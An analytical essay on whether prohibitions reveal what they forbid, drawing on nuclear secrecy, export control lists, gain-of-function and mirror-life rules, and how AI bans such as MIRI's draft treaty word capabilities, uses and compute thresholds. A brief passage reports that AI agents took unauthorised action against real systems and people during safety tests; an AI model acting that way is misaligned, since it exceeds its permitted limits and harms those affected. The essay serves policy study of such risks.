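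Safeguards work best on material that a state has declared. In 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had been running a secret weapons programme. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea did so after announcing its withdrawal. Despite these failures, MIRI notes, people generally credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been. None of the failures suggests that the treaty's wording made any state want nuclear weapons.

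### Do equipment lists serve as shopping lists?

Article III also bars members from exporting equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making fissionable material to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to that material. Exporters need to know which equipment this covers, so a group of supplier states called the Zangger Committee wrote a list. *Export controls* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) explains that the list became known as the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers IAEA safeguards. The IAEA published it in 1974.

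India had used Canadian and American technology for its test that year, and France, a major supplier, was outside the NPT. The United States therefore brought the main exporters together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, writes that the group tried to keep its work secret but recognised from 1975 that it would have to publish its guidelines in some form, partly because companies could not obey rules they had not seen. Press leaks exposed the group to criticism and added to the pressure to publish. The group published the guidelines in February 1978.

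Critics often complain that such lists help the wrong people. In *GAO Finds US Military's Critical Technologies List Outdated, Useless*, a discussion on the technology website Slashdot, one commenter called an American list of sensitive military technologies a "potential shopping list for the enemy". An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but Evans (2014) makes the argument more carefully in *Revising export control lists*, warning that a very specific description of a controlled item could essentially be a blueprint, which publishing the list makes available to everyone.

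The Pentagon list that the commenter mentioned was secret for its first four years. Halloran (1984) reported in *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs* that officials released it because secrecy had made it less useful and had needlessly alarmed academics about how much it covered. They withheld the entries on nuclear power and cryptography and the military reason for listing each item. This was a sensible compromise, because exporters did not need the reasons to obey the list, and publishing them would have shown an adversary which items mattered most. The published entries included artificial intelligence.

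Evans describes another answer, which is to keep entries broad when people in worrying places already have the skills and resources to make the item. Broad entries reveal less, but they bring in more licence applications and leave more to officials' judgement. Precise entries are easier for exporters to follow, but governments have to update them constantly. The Pentagon stopped updating its list in 2011 after cutting the programme's budget, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, and later took the public version offline.

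Governments can also publish an entry and keep the guidance on it private. Evans reports that the Nuclear Suppliers Group and two similar groups have handbooks to help officials match real goods to the entries, but that only the one concerned with missiles has published its handbook. He suggests that states may value the ambiguity, since more precise public definitions could help someone build a weapon.

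Pakistan's purchases in the 1970s suggest that a control list may help buyers most by showing them which goods are not controlled. Pakistan did not need a list to learn what to buy, because Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran its uranium enrichment programme, had already obtained designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company. Stewart found that Pakistan mainly sought dual-use goods, ordinary industrial products that also have nuclear uses, because the trigger list did not cover them.

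By 1976, Britain knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices also common in lifts. It moved to control their export and privately approached 11 other countries that made or might make them. It did not approach a third group of countries, including Pakistan itself, that could have made them if they wished. This kept the warning mostly among governments that could act on it, although Britain also had diplomatic reasons for not involving the Soviet Union. But private persuasion was slow, and Stewart describes the resulting controls as ad hoc and very uneven.

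The suppliers agreed on a dual-use list in 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, they later added a catch-all control for goods that are on no list. Like the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a catch-all has no published boundary that buyers can stay outside. Its weakness is that it depends on the exporter having some reason to suspect what the buyer intends.

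The complaint that a control list doubles as a shopping list is therefore strongest when an entry describes how a little-known item works, and weak when it names equipment that anyone running a serious nuclear programme already knows they need. Even when buyers learn from a list what to buy, that doesn't help them much if every supplier asks for a licence.

### What the Soviet Union learned from silence

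Physicists tried to keep nuclear research secret before any government required it. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1935 that scientists share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few countries. Leading British physicists thought his ideas unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien. After news of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi to keep work on it secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!"

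That spring, Szilard and his friends proposed that scientists still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Several American and British physicists agreed, and Fermi reluctantly went along for a time.

The French team under Frédéric Joliot did not agree to withhold its results. They doubted that everyone would keep the agreement, and feared losing both the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected the private copies to leak. The danger did not seem urgent to them because they did not expect an atomic bomb for many years. More than a year passed before physicists' censorship of their own work became fairly complete.

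The secrecy was still useful despite the delay. Weart lists several crucial findings from the spring of 1940 that remained unpublished. One concerned a common material for building reactors, which German physicists wrongly rejected in favor of a much scarcer one. The American result might have corrected their mistake.

But Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly inferred that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942, he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet nuclear research programme. A review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb says that Flyorov already thought the work urgent and had failed to persuade colleagues and officials. The missing papers convinced him that a rival was working on a bomb, but they did not give him the idea of one.

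The physicists' silence probably did not start the Soviet bomb programme, because the Soviet leadership already had better evidence. In February 1941, more than a year before Flyorov's letter, V.A. Maslov urged the defence commissar to organise work on military uses of atomic energy, citing mostly foreign research papers (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). According to a summary of Holloway's book by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet researchers learned of the American and German programmes from a *New York Times* article in 1940, and a spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb.

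History Today's *Radioactive Leak* recounts that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that his spies' reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money on a dead end. Material from John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow, and from a source inside the British project gradually reduced his doubts. The missing papers could have helped settle the question, because they were evidence that did not depend on a spy's honesty, but there is no sign that Beria used them this way.

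Stalin authorised new research in September 1942, five months after Flyorov wrote. The Wilson Center Digital Archive attributes the start of the programme to both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports, so the letter may have contributed, but nobody can say how much. The programme stayed small for three years. The use of the bomb had far more effect on Soviet spending than any gap in the journals. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry* explains that Stalin made the programme a high-priority industrial effort only after the United States bombed Hiroshima. He set up a special committee to run it two weeks after the bombing.

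The gap in fission papers was conspicuous because physicists had published so openly on the subject before. Leaving a capability out of an AI treaty would be similarly informative if researchers had discussed it widely until negotiations began, but probably not if few people had ever mentioned it.

### Designs that are secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave nuclear secrecy in the United States a permanent legal basis. It created a category called Restricted Data, which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has released it. Officials normally have to decide to classify a document, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

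From 1964 to 1967, a government laboratory in California tested how much this secrecy protected. In the Nth Country Experiment, named for the unknown next country that might get the bomb, the laboratory wanted to find out whether a few capable physicists with no background in nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources alone, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) explains. It hired physicists who had just finished their doctorates and let them contact the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody would give away an answer through a facial expression.

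They succeeded after about three years. A laboratory official later told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The laboratory never built the bomb.

The physicists noted that they had a great advantage over the scientists of the Second World War because they knew that a bomb could be built. They could also draw on two decades of published research. By the 1960s, then, secrecy could delay a competent team but not stop it from designing a basic weapon.

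That conclusion applies to fewer people than it might seem to. James Frank, who edited the summary report, said that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They could also use the laboratory's computers. They only had to produce a design, whereas a real country would have needed nuclear material too. The report estimated that a plant to make the material would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Secrecy may have protected more advanced weapons better, since the team saw no way to produce a credible hydrogen bomb design without a test.

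When the US Energy Department released the report, it removed even the list of unclassified publications that the physicists had read. They were public, but a list of the useful ones would have saved another team much of the search. This is the attention hazard that Bostrom described, and withholding the list was reasonable because the public loses little without it.

Keeping a secret is much harder once the government has to defend it in court. In 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked from public sources and interviews, without access to secret documents. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The magazine sent material to the Energy Department to check its accuracy, and the government sued to stop publication.

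Judge Robert Warren blocked the article in March. He accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. The lawsuit made the article famous and gave people reason to think Morland had got something important right, because the government was unlikely to sue over a wrong guess. Other amateurs began looking for the secret. One of them, Charles Hansen, described what he had worked out in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed the letter in September. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

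The suppression clearly drew attention to the article, which might otherwise have reached only the magazine's regular readers. Whether it helped anyone get a weapon is much less clear. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of Morland's article or Hansen's letter, and any country that tried would still have needed the materials and industry to build one.

The government had reason to worry, because Morland had gathered scattered facts into an explanation that few people outside the weapons laboratories understood. Its mistake was to fight publicly over something that others could work out from open sources. Born-secret rules work better on weapons laboratory staff, who can lose their jobs and security clearances, than on outsiders, who have no laboratory job or clearance to lose.

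### Chips as a substitute for fissile material

The nuclear record suggests that a treaty can name what it forbids with little risk when making it requires materials or equipment that can be controlled. A reader who first learned of the bomb from the NPT could not build one from its wording alone, and states with the means to build one already knew about it. The rules that restrain those states apply to uranium, plutonium and equipment.

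The specialised chips that developers use to train large models are a possible chokepoint for advanced AI. Like fissile material, the best of these chips come from a few very expensive plants, and a developer needs many of them. The largest data centres also use as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide. MIRI's draft bans superintelligence by name and limits the computation used in training. It would also require states to put any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

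Chips are easier to control than fissile material in one respect. Plutonium remains usable for thousands of years, while chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner, so cutting off new supplies would gradually weaken a secret AI project.

In most other respects, AI chips are harder to control than nuclear materials. Few organisations have any use for enriched uranium, but millions of people and companies use advanced chips for ordinary work. Chips do not give off radiation that a detector could pick up. A developer can also rent them in another country over the internet, whereas nobody can use plutonium remotely. MIRI's draft would give states 120 days to find and gather their covered clusters, which would be a huge task. It estimates that 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, which a small company could easily afford.

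AI models are also easier to copy than bombs. Each bomb needs its own fissile material, so a state that steals a design still has to produce the material. Anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy it almost for free, and running a copy usually takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Controls on chips therefore work best before the first forbidden system exists.

The most serious difference is that better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability. Better design can also reduce the fissile material needed for a bomb, but physics sets a minimum. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for AI.

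Suppose, for illustration, that training a forbidden system today would take several months on 16,384 H100s. If better algorithms halved the number of chips needed every year, 16 H100s could do the same job in the same time after ten years. If they cut the number to a quarter every year, it would take five years to reach 16 chips. A cluster of that size would be just small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft.

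Inspectors could respond by lowering the limit. In urgent cases, MIRI's draft would let the head of its proposed agency immediately change the size of the clusters covered, but the change could last more than thirty days only if a council of states approved it. Each reduction would also cover more ordinary users and add more places to inspect, until the chips were no longer much of a chokepoint.

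States could slow this down by also restricting research into more efficient algorithms, as MIRI proposes. Such a rule would be closer to American secrecy about bomb designs than to safeguards on uranium, and it would have to identify the research it forbids. As algorithms improve, AI treaties may therefore have to rely more on descriptions of what they forbid, which the NPT could leave out.

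## Biology: restricting experiments without pointing to the most dangerous ones

Governments cannot control dangerous biology by restricting a scarce material, as they do with nuclear weapons. Germs occur in nature, laboratories that can grow them are common, and a small team can do important work. Much of the danger comes from knowledge, so a rule that describes forbidden experiments too precisely could reveal some of the knowledge it is meant to contain.

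Mahley (2009), a retired American ambassador who worked on biological weapons treaties, pointed out that these weapons are fairly cheap, easy to hide and effective in tiny quantities, and that nature keeps producing new germs. Mahley (2010), in *A Personal Assessment of the BWC Protocol Negotiations*, compared them with chemical weapons. An inspector who finds the nerve agent sarin can reasonably conclude that someone has a weapons programme, but anthrax may be there because of a weapon or an effort to protect livestock. Mahley put the number of sites able to handle relevant materials in the thousands and thought it was growing almost daily.

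Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo both found that knowledge alone is not enough to make a weapon. Lewis and colleagues note that scientific papers seldom teach the practical skills that laboratory work requires. They also observe that, even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state could build a nuclear weapon, while one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. Biology is somewhere in between and gets closer to the software case as techniques become cheaper.

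### Lists, categories and private review

The simplest way to restrict research is to list the germs and toxins that laboratories may hold only under special rules. The United States does this with its Select Agent list, and the Australia Group has a list for exports. As with the chemical schedules, a hostile reader learns little from entries as well known as anthrax. The greater weakness is that a list cannot include a germ that nobody has discovered or made yet.

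A second method is to regulate kinds of experiment. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council led by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed extra review for seven "experiments of concern". The committee defined them by their results, such as making a disease more contagious or a vaccine useless, so readers learned which results experts feared but not how to produce them. According to Lewis and colleagues, the 2014 US policy covered an experiment only if it fell into one of seven such categories and used one of a small number of listed agents. Researchers could easily tell whether the policy covered their work, but it did not cover hazardous work on unlisted agents.

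In July 2026, the US government replaced that approach with its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026). The policy covers every germ and toxin and bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a germ more dangerous. It lists seven forbidden results, including making a germ more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat, and bringing back an extinct one. The ban applies only if the work could also seriously harm society. Such harms include information hazards, so officials can refuse a project partly because of what people could learn from its results.

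But the policy exempts work done purely on computers, even the design of new germs, unless it involves a country or institution that the government distrusts. Otherwise, the rules apply only once a researcher proposes to make the germ in a laboratory. That is an odd point for the rules to begin if information is much of the danger, because a published design could reach people who would never apply for a federal grant.

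The policy's broad wording leaves honest researchers unsure what they may do. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls but thinks officials could apply this policy far too loosely or far too strictly, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that officials suspended 40 projects in 2025 under an earlier order and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects remain on hold until agencies explain how they will apply the new policy. In mid-November 2026, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's tracker of rule changes, was still telling researchers to watch for that guidance.

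The third method, which the new policy also uses, is to judge each project privately. Researchers must say in writing whether their work might produce a forbidden result. If it might, a panel at their own institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a single federal review body then advises the agency that would pay for the project. The body can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declared harmless. It will publish a yearly report that omits information that might compromise security.

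Private review reveals very little to outsiders, but it also prevents scientists from learning from past decisions which experiments are restricted, so they may avoid useful work or misjudge their own. The review also depends on researchers recognising a danger they may never have considered. And it creates files in which experts explain why particular experiments are dangerous, and those files would be more useful to a thief than any public list.

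None of these federal rules fully covers privately funded research. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that under the previous policy, the government told institutions with federal life-science funding to apply similar oversight to their privately funded work, though it could not regulate that work directly. The 2026 policy also requires such institutions to look for dangerous projects funded by others, but laboratories without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules.

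### The quarrel over definitions in Geneva

Between 1995 and 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement that would have added inspections to the treaty. The Convention bans germs and toxins based on the purpose they are meant for and has no list of banned agents, and Russia wanted something more definite.

According to Ward (2004), *The BWC Protocol*, Russia proposed definitions for more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". Negotiators were already drawing up a list of germs that members would have to declare. Western governments meant the list as examples, but Russia wanted to treat it as complete. Russia also proposed threshold quantities, and a site that held less would count as obeying the treaty.

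Ward argued that these changes would create legal "safe harbors" for weapons work. A state could have developed a germ that was not on the list, or kept a listed germ in an amount just below the threshold and grown more when it wanted to. A Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had broken the Convention only because it did not know what the words meant. Ward suspected Russia of protecting a secret programme, but his objection to the thresholds is sound even if Russia was sincere, because germs multiply.

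Russia's stated reason was also reasonable. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001), a report from the talks, says Russia wanted proper definitions so that it could understand the protocol's scope and assess particular activities. Inspectors do need some agreed terms, but a definition can easily narrow a ban. One disputed proposal in a draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group, the negotiating body, described a biological weapon as a weapon "specifically designed" to cause disease or harm. A flask of deadly germs with no device to spread them might not have met that description.

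The chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise in March 2001. His 210-page text defined only the three basic terms the protocol needed and avoided wording that would have amended the Convention. Rissanen reported that about forty countries had shown support for it by the end of the session in May. In July, the United States rejected the protocol and the talks collapsed.

The dispute over definitions was only one reason for the failure. Mahley wrote that American drug companies feared inspectors would expose their manufacturing secrets, that there were far too many sites to inspect, and that many developing countries cared more about access to technology. He also concluded that any "objective criteria" would have gone out of date before enough states could ratify them, and for the same reason he saw the Convention's lack of a list as an advantage.

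Ward and Mahley argued against definitive lists because states could evade them or science would overtake them, not because readers would get ideas from them. Worry about advertising is therefore a second reason to keep the main prohibition general. But a general prohibition lets members argue endlessly about what it covers, and the Convention still has no inspectors. Many delegates hoped a special conference in 2025 would adopt two less ambitious mechanisms, but CBW Events records that a Russian intervention abruptly halted the plan.

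### Three disputes over publication

A rule can restrict an experiment before it happens, but the hardest arguments have usually started after someone had a result. Lewis and colleagues examined three of these arguments.

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice published an experiment with mousepox, a relative of smallpox. Their altered virus killed mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Readers feared that somebody might alter smallpox the same way and defeat the human vaccine. Australian officials decided that publication was safer, partly because another team might otherwise make a similar virus by accident. Some experts thought the paper helped defenders, since it showed that a vaccine might not be enough and encouraged work on drugs. Two other Australian scientists argued that anyone could have predicted the result, so the team should never have attempted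 the experiment.

The American policy of 2014 would not have caught this work, because mousepox was not one of its listed agents.

The second dispute began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result by a different method. H5N1 did not spread easily between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. A US advisory board recommended against publishing the two papers, and influenza researchers paused such work. Both papers appeared in 2012.

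Supporters said that health officials needed to know which changes to look for in wild birds. Opponents said that the scientists had created the risk they claimed to be studying. Lewis and colleagues describe nature as one of the "bad actors" in this case. Publishing the details helps people who would misuse the virus, but withholding them makes the natural virus harder to monitor.

In the third case, secrecy was probably the mistake. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, and the journal agreed because there was no known treatment. But withholding the sequence also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories finally received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin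 worked.

Lewis and colleagues think disclosure was easier to justify for the toxin than for mousepox. The worst plausible use of the toxin was as a new weapon of terror, because even states had struggled to spread toxins widely. A vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, so the benefits of publishing the mousepox work had to be much larger to justify it.

They draw three recommendations from these cases:

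- Scientists and funders should try to predict hazardous results before the work begins, when they can still change or drop it.
- They should estimate how much the information would help both defenders and people who might misuse it, compared with what is already available.
- If they disclose it, they should do so in the way that most favours defenders.

Lewis and colleagues add that scientists should usually be more careful when they are unsure how dangerous a result is, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one. That advice has limits, since caution in the toxin case delayed the tests that removed the doubt. To favour defenders, scientists can check who receives sensitive data, or publish a finding without drawing attention to its misuse. A treaty drafter can similarly name a forbidden result but send the tests for it only to inspectors.

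### Should anyone look for the next pandemic virus?

In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology biologist Kevin Esvelt takes the first recommendation further, arguing that scientists should not try to find out which animal viruses could cause a pandemic, even if they never alter one. Once they identify such a virus and publish its genome, thousands of people with ordinary laboratory training might be able to make it. Nobody could take the information back, and the number of people able to use it would keep growing.

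His argument depends partly on how many people could make a published virus, as an invented example shows. Suppose that publication allows 10,000 people to make the virus, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in a given year. The yearly risk of a deliberate pandemic is then about 1%. Suppose also that natural pandemics have a 2% chance of starting each year, and that knowing about the virus lets governments prevent a tenth of them. That removes 0.2 percentage points of risk, so publication does five times as much harm as good. If only 1,000 people had the skill, the added risk would be 0.1% and publication would be worthwhile.

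The people who run virus surveys would dispute these numbers, especially the benefit. They hope that knowing which viruses circulate in animals will let health officials watch the right places and develop vaccines and tests early. Microbiologists make a similar case for risky research more broadly. The American Society for Microbiology said that ending the research covered by the 2026 policy would weaken the American response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gronvall, in *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations*, argued that an earlier set of proposed rules would badly damage the country's ability to prevent and treat infectious disease. Gronvall also co-wrote the paper by Lewis and colleagues, so a scientist can take information hazards seriously without supporting broad bans.

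Surveys may not deliver those benefits. In a 2018 article in Nature, the virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued that surveys were unlikely to predict the next pandemic and that governments should spend the money on detecting outbreaks in people. If they are right, Esvelt's case becomes stronger, because surveys have little defensive benefit to weigh against the risk of misuse. His case is weakest for a virus that has already begun to infect people, since doctors then need its genome at once to make tests and vaccines.

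One target of the argument was DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme that the US Agency for International Development announced in October 2021. Its researchers planned to collect samples in several countries, mostly from wildlife, find thousands of unknown viruses and work out which most threatened people. The agency ended the programme in 2023. The BMJ reported that it did so quietly, amid fears about safety. Some of those fears were about accidents while collecting and handling samples, so the decision does not show that officials accepted Esvelt's argument about information.

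### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists publicly asked the world not to build mirror bacteria, which nobody had built. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in Science, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that such bacteria could cause catastrophic harm, partly because the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them.

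This is the closest parallel to a ban on superintelligence. In both cases, experts describe a class of things that does not exist, argue that it could be disastrous and ask everyone to stop before anyone creates it. The scientists also had to decide whether to publish a warning, since doing so in one of the world's most famous journals would draw attention to a danger very few people had considered.

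They wanted a broad discussion among researchers, policymakers, funders, companies and the public, according to the University of Manchester, where one of them works. The university also said that the ability to make mirror bacteria was probably decades away. That delay made publicity safer, because a hostile reader could not act on the warning soon.

Another reason to speak was that some researchers were already working towards mirror bacteria, which they expected to be harmless. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post published on the same day as the Science paper, explains that the researchers thought such organisms would interact too little with ordinary life to do harm. After a fuller discussion, many of them signed the warning. The people nearest to building mirror life already had the idea, and the discussion gave them a reason to abandon it.

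Private conversations had evidently persuaded these signatories before the paper appeared. But the scientists could not have contacted in private everyone who might take up the idea over the following decades, and funders would have struggled to refuse such work without saying why. Publicity was much more useful for reaching potential newcomers than for persuading the few already involved.

The *Science* paper's warning about mirror life may do harm later. NTI's *Risky Business* warns that a sophisticated and well-funded group might try to misuse mirror life. Such warnings make it more likely that such a group will hear of it. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of its basic parts. Al-Zawahiri became interested in germ weapons decades after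 states had developed them, so the two quiet years since the *Science* paper are weak evidence of its eventual effect.

Critics have mostly objected to how much a ban would cover, not to the publicity. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, argued in Nature in 2025 that mirror life was still far out of reach and that broad restrictions could hold back useful research. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because they last longer in the body. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, answers that chemists can already make these molecules without mirror bacteria, and that it seems possible to stop the bacteria without unduly hindering this work. This answer is convincing for now because the line between a molecule and a living organism is clear.

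By late 2026, the request had produced many statements and some funding rules, but no law. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have refused to support attempts to create mirror life, while the British research funder UKRI has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Participants at a 2025 conference on biotechnology signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026, the World Health Organization published guidance that, according to ECOticias' summary in *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026), supports research on mirror molecules and sets red lines around organisms that can reproduce.

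The American policy of July 2026 added a ban on federal funding for creating mirror life. The ban is a six-word footnote, "This includes creation of mirror organisms", to the rule against making germs more harmful. The footnote identifies what the government will not fund without explaining how mirror life might do harm or how anyone might make it. The ban does not bind private or foreign laboratories, and Huxiu reports that no government has formally outlawed the research and that scientists still disagree about whether to do so.

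Even this limited success may be hard to repeat with AI. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts mirror bacteria, which seem to offer few benefits, with nuclear weapons, which gave states a strategic advantage. The mirror bacteria field was also small and poorly funded, so its researchers gave up little by stopping. Companies and governments that want superintelligence would give up far more, so a warning like the biologists' may not persuade them.

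A ban will also become harder to word as the science advances. Banning the finished organism takes only a few words, but by the time somebody has made one it may be too late. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) already mentions several technologies that could be key precursors. If funders restrict those too, they will have to tell researchers which steps are off limits, and a full list would come close to a plan for making the organism.

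## How AI prohibitions describe what they forbid

The drafters of an AI ban, like the funders of mirror biology, can forbid a finished product in a few words or try to describe the steps towards it. Existing and proposed prohibitions describe a use, a capability, an outcome, an input such as computing power, or a line of research. The choice of description affects what a would-be builder can learn from the text and whether an inspector could apply it.

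So far, governments have mostly written their AI prohibitions to cover uses. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) searched laws, guidance, strategies and pending bills for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The jurisdictions, which include Brazil, Japan and the European Union, host no company at the leading edge of AI. By the end of July 2026, the researchers had found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 covered a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome.

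The study leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models, and it excludes military rules. It also counts advice and unpassed bills alongside laws. The figures therefore show how governments tend to word AI prohibitions, but not how much AI they have banned.

### Uses

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, places legally binding restrictions on uses of AI. The restricted uses include scraping facial images, inferring people's political opinions from biometric data, and "real-time remote biometric identification", which means recognising people at a distance while a camera films them. Schwab and colleagues describe these rules as the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in their sample.

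A would-be builder learns almost nothing from Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Companies were selling facial recognition long before the EU restricted it, and the text contains nothing about how to make it work better. The rule does show which uses European legislators find most objectionable, but that reflects a judgement about rights rather than about which technology is powerful.

An inspector can apply the EU's prohibitions without measuring how capable a model is, by finding out what a company sells or what a police force does with its cameras. Checking the exceptions is harder. Police may still use real-time identification in some cases, such as the search for an abducted person, if a judge or an independent authority approves. Schwab and colleagues classify 90% of the prohibitions as conditional in some similar way, so inspectors often have to examine purposes and permissions, as they do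 under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Officials can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. That may be acceptable for facial recognition, since a court can order a company to stop and delete its database. Such a ban would be a poor way to control a system that could do irreversible harm the first time anyone misused it. The system also remains legal to own, and its owner can change its use within an afternoon.

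### Capabilities

The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines mostly concerns what AI systems can do, though it also covers some uses. Its organisers report agreement on six areas, including help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of human control. They want independent evaluators to test models before release, and an international body with the power to audit and certify them.

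The main advantage of forbidding a capability is that developers can be required to show, before release, that a model lacks it. For catastrophic risks, this is a good reason to prefer the campaigners' approach to the one most governments have taken.

National rules give such an agreement little to build on. Schwab and colleagues found that only 43% of the 127 prohibitions fell within the Global Call's six areas. Just one dealt with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none with offensive hacking. Most of the EU's restrictions on surveillance fell outside the six areas, although the campaign mentions mass surveillance elsewhere.

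Few prohibitions cover capabilities, and only about a fifth of those are legally binding, compared with about half of the prohibitions on uses. Ten of the capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, where ethics guidance, as the researchers summarize it, warns against AI "autonomously hurting or deceiving humans".

Other governments describe the same fear of losing control quite differently, so an inspector would check the same model for different things in each place. An assessment framework in the Australian state of New South Wales refers to limits on self-replication and to switches that can shut a system down in real time. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, while the EU's code of practice sets conditions under which developers should not proceed.

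None of the 127 prohibitions sets a threshold at which a capability becomes illegal, and more than half do not specify who would notice a breach. Absolute bans, which are closest to what campaigners mean by a red line, are particularly weak on detection. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no means of detecting a breach.

A capability threshold would make a ban easier to inspect, but it would also give more information to anyone trying to build the banned system. Phrases such as "offensive hacking" refer to dangers that experts have discussed publicly for years. A pass mark on a named test would be more useful to a developer who wanted the forbidden ability, because the developer could use the test to measure progress. Existing capability bans are vague, so they are fairly safe to publish but very hard to enforce.

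Drafters could reduce this conflict by publishing the name of the capability and giving the test only to inspectors, but the tests need work. Among 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, Schwab and colleagues found only two that mention measuring how much a model adds to what a user could already do. An inspector would need that measurement to decide whether a model helps someone make a weapon. Independent evaluators also complain that companies give them inconsistent access, and for days rather than weeks.

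Testing an AI system for a dangerous capability can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. Inspectors may therefore need a secure laboratory in which to run their tests, as well as good tests.

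### Outcomes and the problem of fair warning

An outcome prohibition forbids a harmful result, whatever the system's design or its owner's intention. Superintelligence bans often borrow from this approach by defining a system by the harm it could cause. MIRI's researchers drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Its introduction compares superintelligence with human minds, but its legal definition covers any AI so superhuman that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". ControlAI's British bill similarly refers to the damage a system could do to national security.

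These definitions reveal very little. A reader learns that some experts think an AI could destroy humanity, which is already the subject of bestselling books, but not which methods might produce such an AI.

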